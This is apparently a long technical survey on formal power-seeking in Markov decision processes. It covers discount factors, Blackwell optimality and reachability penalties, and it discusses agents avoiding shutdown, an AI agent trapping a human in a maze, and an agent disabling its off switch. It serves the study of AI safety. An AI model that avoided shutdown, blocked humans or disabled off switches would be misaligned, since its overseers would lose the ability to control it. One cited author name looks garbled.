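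The claim that power-seeking "strengthens" with the horizon is therefore ambiguous. The states' power may rise without changing their ranking. The gap between two states may widen, as it does for R1 and L1, or stay the same, as it does for R1 and X, where it is 1/6 at every γ. It may also shrink to zero as γ approaches 1, as it does for a dead end and the state M from the previous section. M offers a choice of two next states but only one terminal state, and its lead over the dead end is (1−γ)/6. Near γ = 1, seeking power mostly means avoiding lasting losses, and when every available action causes such a loss, the most power-seeking action is the one with the smallest loss.

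### Local junctions and central cells

Mazes without traps are communicating environments, so differences in power between their cells must vanish as the discount factor approaches one. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, report the last part of a series of experiments on formal power in such mazes. The series began with a single agent that could stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The experimenters sampled reward functions by giving every cell an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1. For each sample, they found the optimal policy by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle. They averaged over the samples to estimate the power of each cell, for discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

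On an open 3×3 grid, the centre had the most power. In a maze of 31 cells at γ = 0.01, power was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and cells of the same type had roughly equal power wherever they were. This is close to the theoretical result at γ = 0, where power depends only on the number of possible next cells. Counting the option to stay, a dead end has two possible next cells and a power of 2/3, a corridor cell has three and a power of 3/4, and a junction of three corridors has four and a power of 4/5.

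At γ = 0.99, the highest power had moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions that had equal power for the short-sighted agent now differed in power because one was at least ten steps from the far corner, while the other was within seven steps of every cell. Power also shifted from local junctions to central cells on an irregular grid of 220 cells when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.99.

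Since the agent can reach every cell of the 31-cell maze and stay in any of them, power tends to 31/32, or about 0.97, in every cell as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.99, the tighter form of the limit implies that neighbouring cells differ by less than 0.005 and that cells ten steps apart differ by less than 0.045. By comparison, a dead end and a junction of three corridors differ by 0.13 at γ = 0. The experimenters describe power as more concentrated for agents with long horizons. The heat maps give that impression, but each map's colour scale runs from the lowest power in that map to the highest, so a bright cell at γ = 0.99 may have only slightly more power than a dark one.

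The maps and the theorem are therefore compatible. With a long horizon, the agent usually heads for one of the best cells in the maze and stays there, so its starting position affects only what it earns on the way. Central cells rank highest because they are a short walk from most of the cells the agent might want. As γ rises, the walk takes up a smaller share of the total weight, so the differences in power shrink even though the ranking can become clearer on a rescaled map.

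The experimenters also suggest that if power is concentrated in a few cells, several far-sighted agents might compete for them. The single-agent maps offer little support for this. They show which cells rank highest, but not whether the lead is large enough to be worth fighting over, and in a communicating maze the agent can always visit a central cell later. Competition depends on whether one agent can deny a position to another, which can't be tested without a second agent.

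### When another agent can block the way

Harris and simonsdsuo put two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, in the 31-cell maze. They first trained the human agent as if it were alone, finding an optimal policy for each of its reward functions, and then froze those policies. The AI agent then learned its best response to each frozen policy. This models an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. The two agents' reward functions were statistically independent, so neither agent had a built-in reason to help or harm the other.

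A state in this experiment records both agents' positions, which gives 961 states when the agents can share a cell and 930 when they cannot. The experimenters computed each agent's power at every state and measured the correlation between the two agents' power across states. A negative correlation means that the human tends to have less power in states where the AI has more.

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
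|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative even though the goals are independent. When the agents can share a cell, the conflict is weaker at the longer horizon. Forbidding them to share a cell weakens the conflict for short-sighted agents and strengthens it for far-sighted ones.

At γ = 0.1, the human and the AI each lose an immediate move when they are next to each other. This reduces both agents' power, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which makes the correlation less negative. At γ = 0.99, the main effect comes from a dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right. The AI's power is highest when the human is in the corridor and the AI is close enough to block the only exit, and the human's power is low in the same states.

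The theorem about communicating environments does not guarantee that the human's losses vanish as γ rises. A single agent in the maze can always walk out of a dead end, but a blocked human can leave only if the AI moves. A position that an agent could leave when alone can therefore cause a lasting loss when another agent controls the exit.

Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that signs of the blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9. They describe this as anecdotal and do not show the data, so it is weak evidence for a threshold. The correlations come from one maze and two discount factors, and the human agent never adapts to the AI, which may exaggerate how easily the human is trapped. Correlation ignores scale, as do the colours on the heat maps. The correlation is −0.45 at both discount factors, so the two agents' powers are equally strongly related across states in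 both cases, but the amounts at stake may differ.

### What counts as the same state

All of these results depend on which situations count as the same state. A critic of the theory objected that this makes formal power too easy to change. In any environment with a fixed number of actions, we can add to each state a log of every action so far. The log affects nothing else, but it grows with every action, so the agent can never return to an earlier state. Two different histories also never lead to the same state.

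The new environment is a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. Even at the dead end X, each further action adds an entry to the log and so leads to a new state. The future looks the same from every state, so if rewards are independent and identically distributed over these enlarged states, every state has the same power at every γ, not only in the limit. The critic argued that a harmless record should not remove the usual reasons for avoiding shutdown. Realistic environments may also contain such a record implicitly, for instance if past actions can be inferred from the present positions of particles.

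Turner accepted the calculation that most reward functions in the environment with the log do not favour any particular kind of action. But he replied that adding the log to the state changes what "most reward functions" means. A reward function over the original states becomes one that ignores the log, and its optimal policies do not change. If most of the original reward functions favoured avoiding shutdown, their translations still do. Drawing rewards independently for each enlarged state gives a different distribution, made up almost entirely of reward functions that depend on the exact sequence of past actions. Such functions can reward any behaviour, including going straight to X, so it is unsurprising that no tendency survives. Turner expects the goals people give to AI systems to be more structured than these functions.

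The critic answered that a log may be a tiny part of a large state, and that something similar happens when a security camera records a robot. Turner replied that structure matters here, not size. The log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, while a camera records only what happens in the room. A destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording, so it still loses options in the usual way.

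Turner also denied that a theorist can choose the states freely. He argued that an agent's design fixes how it encodes observations and actions, and the environment determines what follows from each action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, someone might claim that the "game over" screen is really an enormous number of different final states. Turner conceded that if the agent's reward function could distinguish them, most optimal policies would head for the ghosts at once. But whether it can depends on the agent, and a reward function based on ordinary screen images cannot. Other participants pointed out that someone still has to choose the agent's design, and that a single practical problem allows many encodings. Turner replied that a forecast should then include beliefs about which designs people will build.

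Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a similar point with an environment called Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might only count sheep. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave. In the eight-state world, three such states are enough to give Dreamland more power than R1 if the agent can also stay in each. Their power is 3/4 at every γ, compared with 2/3 for R1 and 1/2 for the original X. Entering Dreamland is also optimal at least as often as going right for most reward functions.

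Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by offering it to them. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The same doubt would then apply to the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state.

Turner's reply about Pac-Man accepts the first possibility for agents whose reward functions distinguish the sheep-counting states. The dilemma is harder to escape for agents with structured goals, which Turner appeals to in his answer about the log. If most goals that people actually give AI systems treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, assuming independent rewards overstates Dreamland's power. It may also overstate the power of staying active, if many of the futures that shutdown rules out differ only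 in ways those goals ignore. A longer horizon does not resolve this, because the three-state Dreamland keeps its lead over R1 at every discount factor.

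## How close to one the discount factor has to be

Results at γ = 1 carry over to discount factors close enough to one. Whether an actual agent's discount factor, such as 0.99, is close enough depends on the environment and the reward function. When X gives 0.6 and R1 and R2 give 1, the best first move from S changes at γ = 0.6 and stays the same for all higher γ. For other reward functions, the last change happens at a much higher γ.

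### When the best policy changes

An optimal policy shift is a change in the set of optimal policies as γ varies, with the reward function held fixed. Some environments rule shifts out whatever the rewards. In their early draft, Turner and colleagues prove that, when actions have deterministic outcomes, some reward function produces a shift at a state exactly when two of its next states, A and B, meet both of these conditions:

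- B leads directly to some state C, and A does not.
- Either the agent cannot enter C directly from where it starts, or an agent at A can neither stay there nor step to B.

Suitable rewards then force a choice between more reward now and more reward later. For example, if C can't be reached directly, rewards of 0.1 at A, 1 at C and 0 elsewhere create this choice. Moving to A is best when γ is close to zero, but Turner calculates that moving to B becomes better by γ ≈ 0.115 at the latest.

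At S, the states X and R0 meet the conditions, because R0 leads to R1, which the agent can't enter from X or directly from S. S is the only state in the eight-state world that allows a shift. L1's formal power falls as γ rises, even though the best policy from L1 never changes.

The conditions are easy to meet, so Turner expects most deterministic environments to allow shifts. Some reward functions may still produce none. For example, if only one state gives a positive reward and actions are deterministic, the shortest path to that state is best at every γ.

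### How often it can change

A policy's value from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two policies tie only where the numerator of the difference between their values is zero, and a polynomial has at most as many zeros as its degree. The draft concludes from this that two visit distributions can switch order at most 2n − 2 times in a deterministic environment with n states. Turner's dissertation allows random transitions and gives a limit of 2n − 1, a slight improvement on an older limit of 2n + 1. For eight states, the draft's limit is 14 and the dissertation's is 15. Turner conjectures that the true maximum is n − 1.

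The maximum number of changes in the best policy cannot be much lower. For any odd number N and any N − 1 discount factors, *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) constructs an environment with N + 1 states in which the better of two policies changes at exactly those discount factors. One action gives a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. The other sends the agent down a chain of states, with rewards chosen so that their discounted sum equals 1 at each of the N − 1 discount factors. These rewards depend on actions as well as states, so the count is not exactly comparable with Turner's, but it shows that the maximum grows in proportion to the number of states. As γ rises, the best policy can switch back and forth between the same two plans many times instead of moving steadily from short-term to long-term plans.

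David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite environment has a policy that stays optimal for all discount factors γ above some threshold. There are finitely many policies, and the ranking of any two changes only finitely many times as γ increases, so the last change happens at some γ below one. Any policy that is optimal beyond that point is Blackwell-optimal.

Blackwell-optimal policies are always average-optimal, but many average-optimal policies are not Blackwell-optimal. Suppose L1 gives a reward of 1 and every other state on the left gives 0. An agent at L0 that goes to L2, then moves to L1 and stays there, gets the best possible long-run average reward. But it would have collected one more step's reward by going straight to L1, so its policy is not optimal at any γ between 0 and 1. In a larger environment, a detour of a million steps would also be average-optimal.

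Turner and colleagues' theorem that average-optimal policies tend not to end up staying in any given state concerns long-run average reward alone. It applies to a discounting agent only if γ is high enough that the agent's optimal policies are also average-optimal. This is a weaker requirement than Blackwell optimality.

### Near ties

No single threshold below one works for every reward function. Suppose X gives 1−ε instead of 0.6, while R1 and R2 still give 1. Going right is then better only when γ exceeds 1−ε, which can be arbitrarily close to one. At γ = 0.99, for example, an optimal agent still enters X if X gives 0.995. The draft uses a four-state version of this example, where the agent can go directly to one terminal state or through a corridor to another.

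Such reward functions become rare as γ approaches one. With independent uniform rewards in the four-state version, the best first move at γ differs from the move with the higher long-run average reward for a share (1−γ)/3 of reward functions, which is 3.3 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 0.33 per cent at γ = 0.99. An agent that has not yet switched to the corridor also loses little average reward, less than 1−γ per step in the long run. But if the direct route leads to shutdown, whether the agent shuts down depends on a tiny difference in reward.

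### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor of an environment with a given reward function as the smallest value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This value can be higher than the discount factor above which one Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, the first of three actions is always worth 1, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9. The second action is best between γ = 1/4 and γ = 1/2, and the first is optimal from γ = 1/2 onward. But the third action ties with the first at γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4 rather than 1/2. A program that looks for any optimal policy at γ = 3/4 could return the third action, which is not Blackwell-optimal.

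Grand-Clément and Petrik wanted an upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor because anyone who knows one can find average-optimal policies with the fast, general algorithms that exist for discounted problems. They write the discount factors at which two policies tie as zeros of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. This polynomial is also zero at γ = 1, and number theory limits how close two different zeros of such a polynomial can be. The bound holds for any finite environment with rational rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely loose.

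Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, tighten it a great deal. A policy is optimal exactly when no change at a single state improves it, so they only need to compare policies that differ at one state. This gives polynomials of degree at most n − 1 instead of 2n − 1, with much smaller coefficients. If W is the largest absolute reward, with all rewards whole numbers, and M is a common denominator for all transition probabilities, every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal once

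γ/(1−γ) > 4 · W · M^(n−1) · (the largest binomial coefficient for n+1).

For deterministic environments, where M = 1, a milder condition guarantees average optimality when n is at least 5, namely that γ/(1−γ) exceeds 4W(n³−n)/6.

The eight-state world with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 shows how far apart these bounds are. Multiplying all the rewards by five makes them whole numbers without changing any optimal policy, so W = 5.

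| | γ above which the result holds | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Actual threshold | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Grand-Clément and Petrik, Blackwell optimality | within 10^−112 of 1 | about 10^112 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, Blackwell optimality | 0.9996 | 2,521 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues, average optimality | 0.9994 | 1,681 |

The factor W accounts for near ties. If X gives 0.995 against a reward of 1, the smallest whole-number rewards in the same proportion are 199 and 200, and the required horizon grows accordingly. If rewards can be any real numbers, no bound exists that depends only on the size of the environment and its rewards.

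At γ = 0.99, with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the newer bounds guarantee Blackwell optimality only for deterministic environments of up to five states. If transitions can depend on fair coin flips, the limit is three states. A larger environment may still have a low threshold, as the eight-state world does, but finding out requires examining its structure.

High thresholds do occur, and they need not involve near ties in reward. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an environment in which the agent can wait at no cost or pay to enter a gamble. In a simple case, each attempt costs 1 and the agent needs k heads in a row to reach a state that pays 1 per step forever. Any tail sends it back to the start, where it can try again. An attempt is worth its cost only if

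γ^k/(1−γ) > 2^k.

At γ = 0.99, the optimal agent gambles if it needs six heads in a row but waits forever if it needs seven. If it needs 29 heads, which takes 30 states to model, it gambles only if its effective horizon is more than about 537 million steps. An agent that never tries isn't even average-optimal, because repeated attempts eventually succeed with probability one.

This construction depends on chance. In deterministic environments, the horizon needed for average optimality grows at most in proportion to Wn³, but the horizon needed for Blackwell optimality can grow faster than any power of n. Allamigeon and colleagues show that, for fixed W and infinitely many n, the Blackwell horizon exceeds exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. Their upper bound grows roughly like exp(√n · log n), and closing the gap is an open problem. The extreme horizons in deterministic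 environments therefore come from ranking policies that have the same long-run average, such as those that differ only in the rewards the agent collects on the way. The smaller horizon, for average optimality, is the relevant one for predicting which long-run outcomes an agent reaches.

### Do tendencies require shifts?

The early draft also defines instrumental convergence as a difference in how often two options are optimal across reward functions. It states that such a difference exists exactly when some visit distribution's probability of being optimal varies with γ, and concludes that there is no instrumental convergence where shifts cannot occur.

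At γ = 0, if actions are deterministic and rewards are independent, identically distributed and continuous, every next state is equally likely to have the highest reward and so to be optimal. If one option is optimal more often than another at some higher γ, their probabilities of being optimal must have changed as γ increased.

In one of the draft's examples, the agent chooses between a terminal state and a corridor state that leads to two other terminal states. With uniform rewards, entering the corridor is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from one half to two thirds as γ goes from 0 to 1. The same example shows why the rewards must be continuous. If each state's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and ties are split evenly, entering the corridor is still more likely to be optimal, but the probability is 7/12 at every γ.

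Turner's dissertation keeps only part of the claim. It proves, for deterministic environments where no visit distribution is dominated, that instrumental convergence implies a probability that varies with γ, and it lists the general versions as conjectures. Under the same restriction, it proves that all options are equally likely to be optimal if shifts cannot occur.

The restriction matters because the draft also counts choices later on the agent's path. An agent that starts at R1 moves to R2 only if R2 has the higher reward, and then stays there. Of the paths that begin with this move, the one that stays at R2 is optimal half the time, and the one that returns to R1 is dominated and almost never optimal. These probabilities are the same at every γ, and neither R1 nor R2 allows a shift, so the draft's general claim is false when later choices count.

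The argument from γ = 0 still works for the agent's first choice. With independent, identically distributed and continuous rewards, any inequality between first moves in a deterministic environment arises because the agent cares about later rewards. This might suggest that a short enough horizon removes the tendency.

### Trading horizon for reward

A short horizon removes the tendency only if the rewards do not already contain long-run value. An agent with discount factor γ acts optimally exactly when each action maximises the expected optimal value V∗ of the next state. Turner concludes that we can give a greedy agent the V∗ of a long-horizon task as its reward function. The greedy agent maximises only the next state's expected reward, but its optimal policies are exactly those of the long-horizon agent.

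In an environment with three states, an agent at A can stay there or move to B. From B it must move to C, where it remains. The rewards are 0.6 at A, 0 at B and 1 at C, so leaving A is best when γ exceeds 0.6.

| State | Original reward | V∗ at γ = 0.9 | Equivalent reward for γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 5 |

With the original rewards, a greedy agent stays at A forever because 0.6 is more than 0. With V∗ as its reward, it moves to B because 9 is more than 8.7, and so ends up at C. The original task requires the agent to give up immediate reward by moving to B, but the same move increases its immediate reward when that reward is V∗.

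The same trade works for any other discount factor γ′ between 0 and 1. The new reward for a state is V∗ minus γ′ times the expected V∗ of the next state under the long-horizon agent's best policy. The last column gives these rewards for γ′ = 0.5. A's reward, for example, is 8.7 − 0.5·9 = 4.2. An agent with γ′ = 0.5 gets a value of 8.4 by staying at A and 8.7 by leaving, so it leaves, even though B's immediate reward is slightly lower than A's.

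Turner proves that the sets of policies that can be optimal for some reward function are the same at every discount factor. We therefore cannot infer an agent's discount factor from its behaviour without knowing something about its reward function. For example, an agent with a low discount factor could avoid shutdown because of outcomes a thousand steps away if its immediate reward already reflected them, as it might when an overseer scores each step by its expected long-run results.

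The trade also changes what we should expect across many reward functions. In the corridor example, a greedy agent with independent uniform rewards enters the corridor half the time. If we replace those rewards with their optimal values at γ = 0.99, the greedy agent enters 66.5 per cent of the time, exactly as often as an agent with the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.99.

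## Exact goal-reaching values and temporal distances

A goal-reaching value is the largest expected value of γ^T, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal. A designer who can change the reward function can use it to offset a change in γ, but here the goal fixes the reward function. Any change in the value as γ varies is therefore due to γ alone. The values below are exact, so they don't contain the errors of values learned from data.

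### From arriving soon to arriving at all

If actions have deterministic outcomes, the best policy takes the shortest route, and a goal d steps away is worth γ^d. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses a value of this kind to train a robot's backup policy, which must steer the robot into a safe region before it enters any failure state. The paper proves that, with deterministic dynamics, a state has a positive value exactly when the robot can safely reach the region from it. This holds for every γ between 0 and 1, so γ changes the values but not which states have positive value or which route is best.

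γ matters more when outcomes are random. For any fixed policy, γ^T rises with γ whenever the agent arrives, so a goal-reaching value never falls as γ rises. Formal power has no such guarantee, as L1 in the eight-state world shows. As γ approaches one, γ^T approaches 1 for every finite T and stays at 0 if the agent never arrives. The expected value of γ^T therefore approaches the probability of ever reaching the goal.

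Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prove that the same limit holds for the best policy, even though the best policy may change with γ. Their proof assumes that the limit exists, which it does because the value never falls as γ rises and cannot exceed 1. That monotonicity also gives a shorter proof, because it makes the limit the least upper bound over all γ below 1, and we can take least upper bounds over policies and over discount factors in either order.

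If a policy is certain to reach the goal, its value near γ = 1 is about 1 − (1−γ)·E[T], where T is the time it takes to get there. If the policy may fail, the leading term is its probability of reaching the goal instead of 1. An agent with γ close enough to 1 therefore first maximises its probability of reaching the goal, and uses expected time only to choose between policies with the same probability.

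Suppose one route takes 10 steps but has a 10% chance of permanent failure, while another always takes 30 steps. The risky route has value 0.9·γ^10 and the safe route has value γ^30.

| γ | Risky route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.314 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | 0.814 | 0.740 |
| 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.970 |

The agent switches to the safe route at γ ≈ 0.995. At γ = 0.99, with an effective horizon of 100 steps, it still accepts a 10 per cent chance of never arriving to save 20 steps.

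At γ = 1, the value doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. Yun and colleagues point out that any first action that keeps safe arrival possible is therefore optimal. In a two-way corridor, this includes a step away from the goal, since the agent can turn round later. An agent that keeps choosing such steps never arrives, even though each choice looks optimal at the time. Any γ below 1 removes this problem, because each step away from the goal then lowers the value.

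### Converting a value into steps

Dividing the logarithm of a goal-reaching value by log γ gives a temporal distance in steps. If the agent is certain to reach the goal in d steps, this distance is d for every γ. If the number of steps T is random, the distance is the fixed number of steps that the agent would consider equally good, which economists call a certainty equivalent.

In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) study the general form of this conversion, (1/a) · log E[e^(aT)]. Setting a = log γ gives the temporal distance. For a given distribution of bounded arrival times, this distance changes continuously from the shortest possible time as γ approaches zero to the expected time as γ approaches one.

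At low γ, only the earliest arrivals carry any weight. If the shortest possible time is m steps and has probability q, the value is about q·γ^m. The conversion gives m + log q/log γ, and the second term vanishes as γ approaches zero. At high γ, the conversion is about

E[T] − (1−γ) · Var(T)/2,

so variation in arrival time makes a goal count as closer than its expected time. No γ below one can make it count as farther.

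These limits hold only if the agent is certain to reach the goal. If it arrives with probability p, the conversion adds log p/log γ steps to the distance computed from successful trips alone. When p = 0.99, the added distance is 1 step at γ = 0.99, about 10 steps at γ = 0.999 and about 100 at γ = 0.9999. It grows without limit as γ approaches one, even though the goal-reaching value approaches 0.99. The expected time is also infinite, since it includes trips that never end. A large temporal distance at high γ can therefore result from a long journey or a small risk of failure.

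For a given γ, temporal distances satisfy the triangle inequality, even with random transitions. The distance from s to g is at most the distance from s to w plus the distance from w to g. This holds because the agent can always travel through w. If it does, the expected discounts for the two legs multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

In *Learning Temporal Distances*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from discounted visit shares instead of arrival times. For each policy, they divide the share of discounted time that the agent spends at the goal when it starts there by the share when it starts at s. Their successor distance is the logarithm of this ratio, minimised over policies. An agent starting at s makes the same pattern of visits once it arrives, but T steps later, so its share is E[γ^T] times as large. The successor distance is therefore minus the logarithm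 of the goal-reaching value, and dividing it by −log γ converts it into steps.

Myers and colleagues prove the triangle inequality for this distance in stochastic environments. They also describe a special case in which the agent can remain at any state and the distance reduces to the time needed to reach the goal. This reduction also requires the arrival time to be predictable. If it is random, the distance is less than the expected time, even when the agent can stay at the goal.

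### A certain route or a gamble

An agent can choose a route that always takes 10 steps or one that takes 2 or 30 steps with equal probability. The second route takes 16 steps on average. The figures below, like those for the two routes above and the corridor that follows, are calculated from the definition and are not published results.

| γ | Value of the certain route | Value of the gamble | Gamble converted into steps |
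|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.426 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.860 | 15.0 |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 15.9 |

The gamble is better until γ reaches about 0.932, where the effective horizon is about 15 steps. At γ = 0.9, nearly all the gamble's value comes from the chance of arriving in 2 steps. Even if the bad outcome meant never arriving, the gamble would be worth 0.405, which is still more than the certain route.

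A longer horizon weakens the agent's preference for risky timing but never reverses it. At γ = 0.99, the agent prefers reaching the goal in exactly 10 steps to taking the gamble, but prefers the gamble to reaching the goal in exactly 16 steps, which is worth 0.851. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, note that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking over the random date of a fixed prize. In their experiment with real incentives, almost all subjects violated this prediction.

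People who show this violation may still be consistent over time. Mu and colleagues assume that a person prefers earlier dates and that adding the same independent delay to two options never changes the choice between them. Rules that satisfy these assumptions and some mild technical conditions can average the conversion over several values of a, including positive ones, which give extra weight to late arrivals. A person following some of these rules would avoid risky timing. However, an agent that maximises the expected value of γ^T prefers risky timing at every γ between 0 and 1.

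### Averaging over goals in a corridor

A single goal-reaching value measures access to one state. Averaging over goals measures how well placed a state is, which is more like formal power. For example, suppose an agent in a corridor of 101 cells, numbered 0 to 100, can move one cell left or right or stay put, and each cell is equally likely to be the goal. If the goal is the agent's own cell, the goal-reaching value is 1.

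Cell 50, the centre, has two goals at each distance from 1 to 50, while cell 0 has one goal at each distance from 1 to 100. The last column of the table gives results with a one-way door between cells 25 and 26, which the agent can pass only from left to right. The door does not affect the average from cell 0, because every trip from there goes right.

| γ | Centre | End (cell 0) | Centre's lead | Centre, with one-way door |
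|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.187 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.181 |
| 0.975 | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.199 | 0.463 |
| 0.99 | 0.784 | 0.631 | 0.153 | 0.607 |
| 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.952 | 0.024 | 0.727 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.743 |

Without the door, the centre's lead is

γ(1−γ^50)² / (101(1−γ)).

The central position's lead over the end is zero at γ = 0, where only the agent's own cell counts, and falls to zero again in the limit at γ = 1. It peaks near γ = 0.975, where the effective horizon is about 40 steps. A short-sighted agent gains little from a central position because most cells are beyond its horizon from either starting point. A very far-sighted agent gains little because discounting barely penalizes the longer walk from the end. For the same reason, all states in a communicating environment have equal formal power at γ = 1.

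With the door, the centre and cell 0 still differ at γ = 1, because an agent at the centre can reach only 75 of the 101 cells, while an agent at cell 0 can reach all of them. The centre has the higher average until γ reaches about 0.988, because most of the cells that can't be reached from it are far away. Above that, cell 0 has the higher average.

The size of the lasting loss depends heavily on the reward functions. Averaged over single goals, the difference between cell 0 and the centre at γ = 1 is 26/101, or about 0.257. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, formal power at γ = 1 is 101/102 from cell 0 and 75/76 from the centre, a difference of only 0.003. This difference is smaller because an agent with a reward in every cell can usually find another cell almost as good as the best one it has lost, whereas an agent with a single goal has no substitute if that goal is behind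 the door.

### Reaching a goal once and holding it

The average over single goals is close to a special case of formal power. Turner and colleagues allow any bounded distribution over reward functions, including one that picks a state at random and gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there and 0 elsewhere. If the agent can stay in any state, the normalised optimal value for such a reward function equals the goal-reaching value, as it does for R2.

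Formal power also excludes the starting state's reward, so if A is the average goal-reaching value over n states, formal power is (A − (1−γ)/n)/γ. At the centre of the corridor without a door, with γ = 0.99, formal power is 0.792 and the average goal-reaching value is 0.784. The two measures are equal at γ = 1.

They can part when the agent cannot hold the goal. For any goal, the normalised optimal value is

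(goal-reaching value) × (the goal's holding share).

The holding share is the largest normalised discounted count of visits to the goal that an agent starting there can achieve. It is 1 if the agent can stay there for certain. At L2, where the agent cannot stay, it is 1/(1+γ). At L0, which the agent can never revisit, it is 1−γ, which falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

When the agent starts at S and its goal is L0, the goal-reaching value is γ and the normalised optimal value is γ(1−γ). As γ approaches 1 and the horizon grows, the goal-reaching value rises to 1, but the normalised optimal value peaks at 1/4 when γ = 1/2 and then falls to zero, because a single visit to L0 makes up a vanishing share of the horizon.

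The reward rule changes how starting points in that environment compare when their values at γ = 1 are averaged over all eight states as goals. If the agent only has to reach the goal once, the average is the fraction of states it can reach. If it collects reward for every step at the goal, the average is the mean, across states, of the largest long-run share of time it can spend at each state.

| Starting state | Reaching the goal once | Long-run share of time at the goal |
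|---|---|---|
| S | 1.000 | 0.563 |
| L0 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| R0 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| L1 | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| R1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| X | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An agent that moves from L0 to L1 can never return to L0. This lowers the first measure but not the second, because the agent could never have spent a lasting share of its time at L0. The first measure is also the same at L1 and R1, because the agent can reach two states from each. Only the second reflects that the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2.

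An agent may need to reach a goal only once, as a courier does with an address, or to maintain it, as a heating system does with a temperature. Results about long-run average reward at γ = 1 do not automatically apply to goals that an agent only needs to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues overlook this difference in one result. They define a version of reachability that rewards similarity to the target at every step, and state that it equals first-arrival reachability when only the exact target counts. In their proof, the agent receives reward at every step after arrival. This assumes that the agent can stay at the target, so the result fails for goals such as L2. The error does not affect their main method, which uses the first-arrival definition.

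### Discounted reachability as a penalty

Krakovna and colleagues use goal-reaching values to discourage side effects, such as breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Their agent receives its task reward minus a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state, such as the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing. They calculate how much lower each state's goal-reaching value is from the current state than from the baseline, count any increase as zero, and average over all states. They call the result relative reachability. The goal-reaching values use a separate discount factor from the one the agent applies to its rewards.

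An earlier kind of penalty considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline. It reached its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Averaging the loss of reachability over all states makes the penalty depend on how much reachability the agent has lost. An environment with two vases has four possible states, since each vase can be intact or broken. Breaking one vase gives a penalty of (1+γ)/4 relative to leaving both intact, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches one.

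With γ = 1, the penalty applies only to changes that the agent cannot undo. With a lower γ, it also applies to reversible changes, since undoing them takes time. In the corridor example, the baseline is the cell where the agent would have stayed. In the corridor without a door, the penalty for a step from the centre towards either end is (1−γ^51)/101. The penalty for passing through the one-way door from cell 25 is (1−γ^26)/(101(1−γ)).

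| γ | Step the agent can take back | Step through the one-way door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.257 |

The penalty for the irreversible step is about 9 times the penalty for the reversible one at γ = 0.9 and 57 times at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon therefore makes lasting losses stand out more clearly in the penalty, much as it does in differences in formal power.

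A small penalty for reversible changes can still alter behaviour. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The penalty is measured against a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start, so the baseline vase soon breaks. At γ = 0.99, an agent that has saved the vase keeps being penalised for being some steps away from the states with a broken vase, so after collecting its reward it puts the vase back on the belt. At γ = 1, it leaves the vase off the belt, because it could still break the vase at any time and so has not lost access to any state.

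Changing the baseline to compare each action only with doing nothing at that step also solved the problem, and the agent left the vase safe at both discount factors. In another environment, the agent could disable an off switch that would have stopped it before it reached its goal. With the baseline of doing nothing since the start, relative reachability failed to prevent this at either discount factor when it penalised only decreases in reachability, but it succeeded when it penalised increases as well.

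### Discounting in safety analysis

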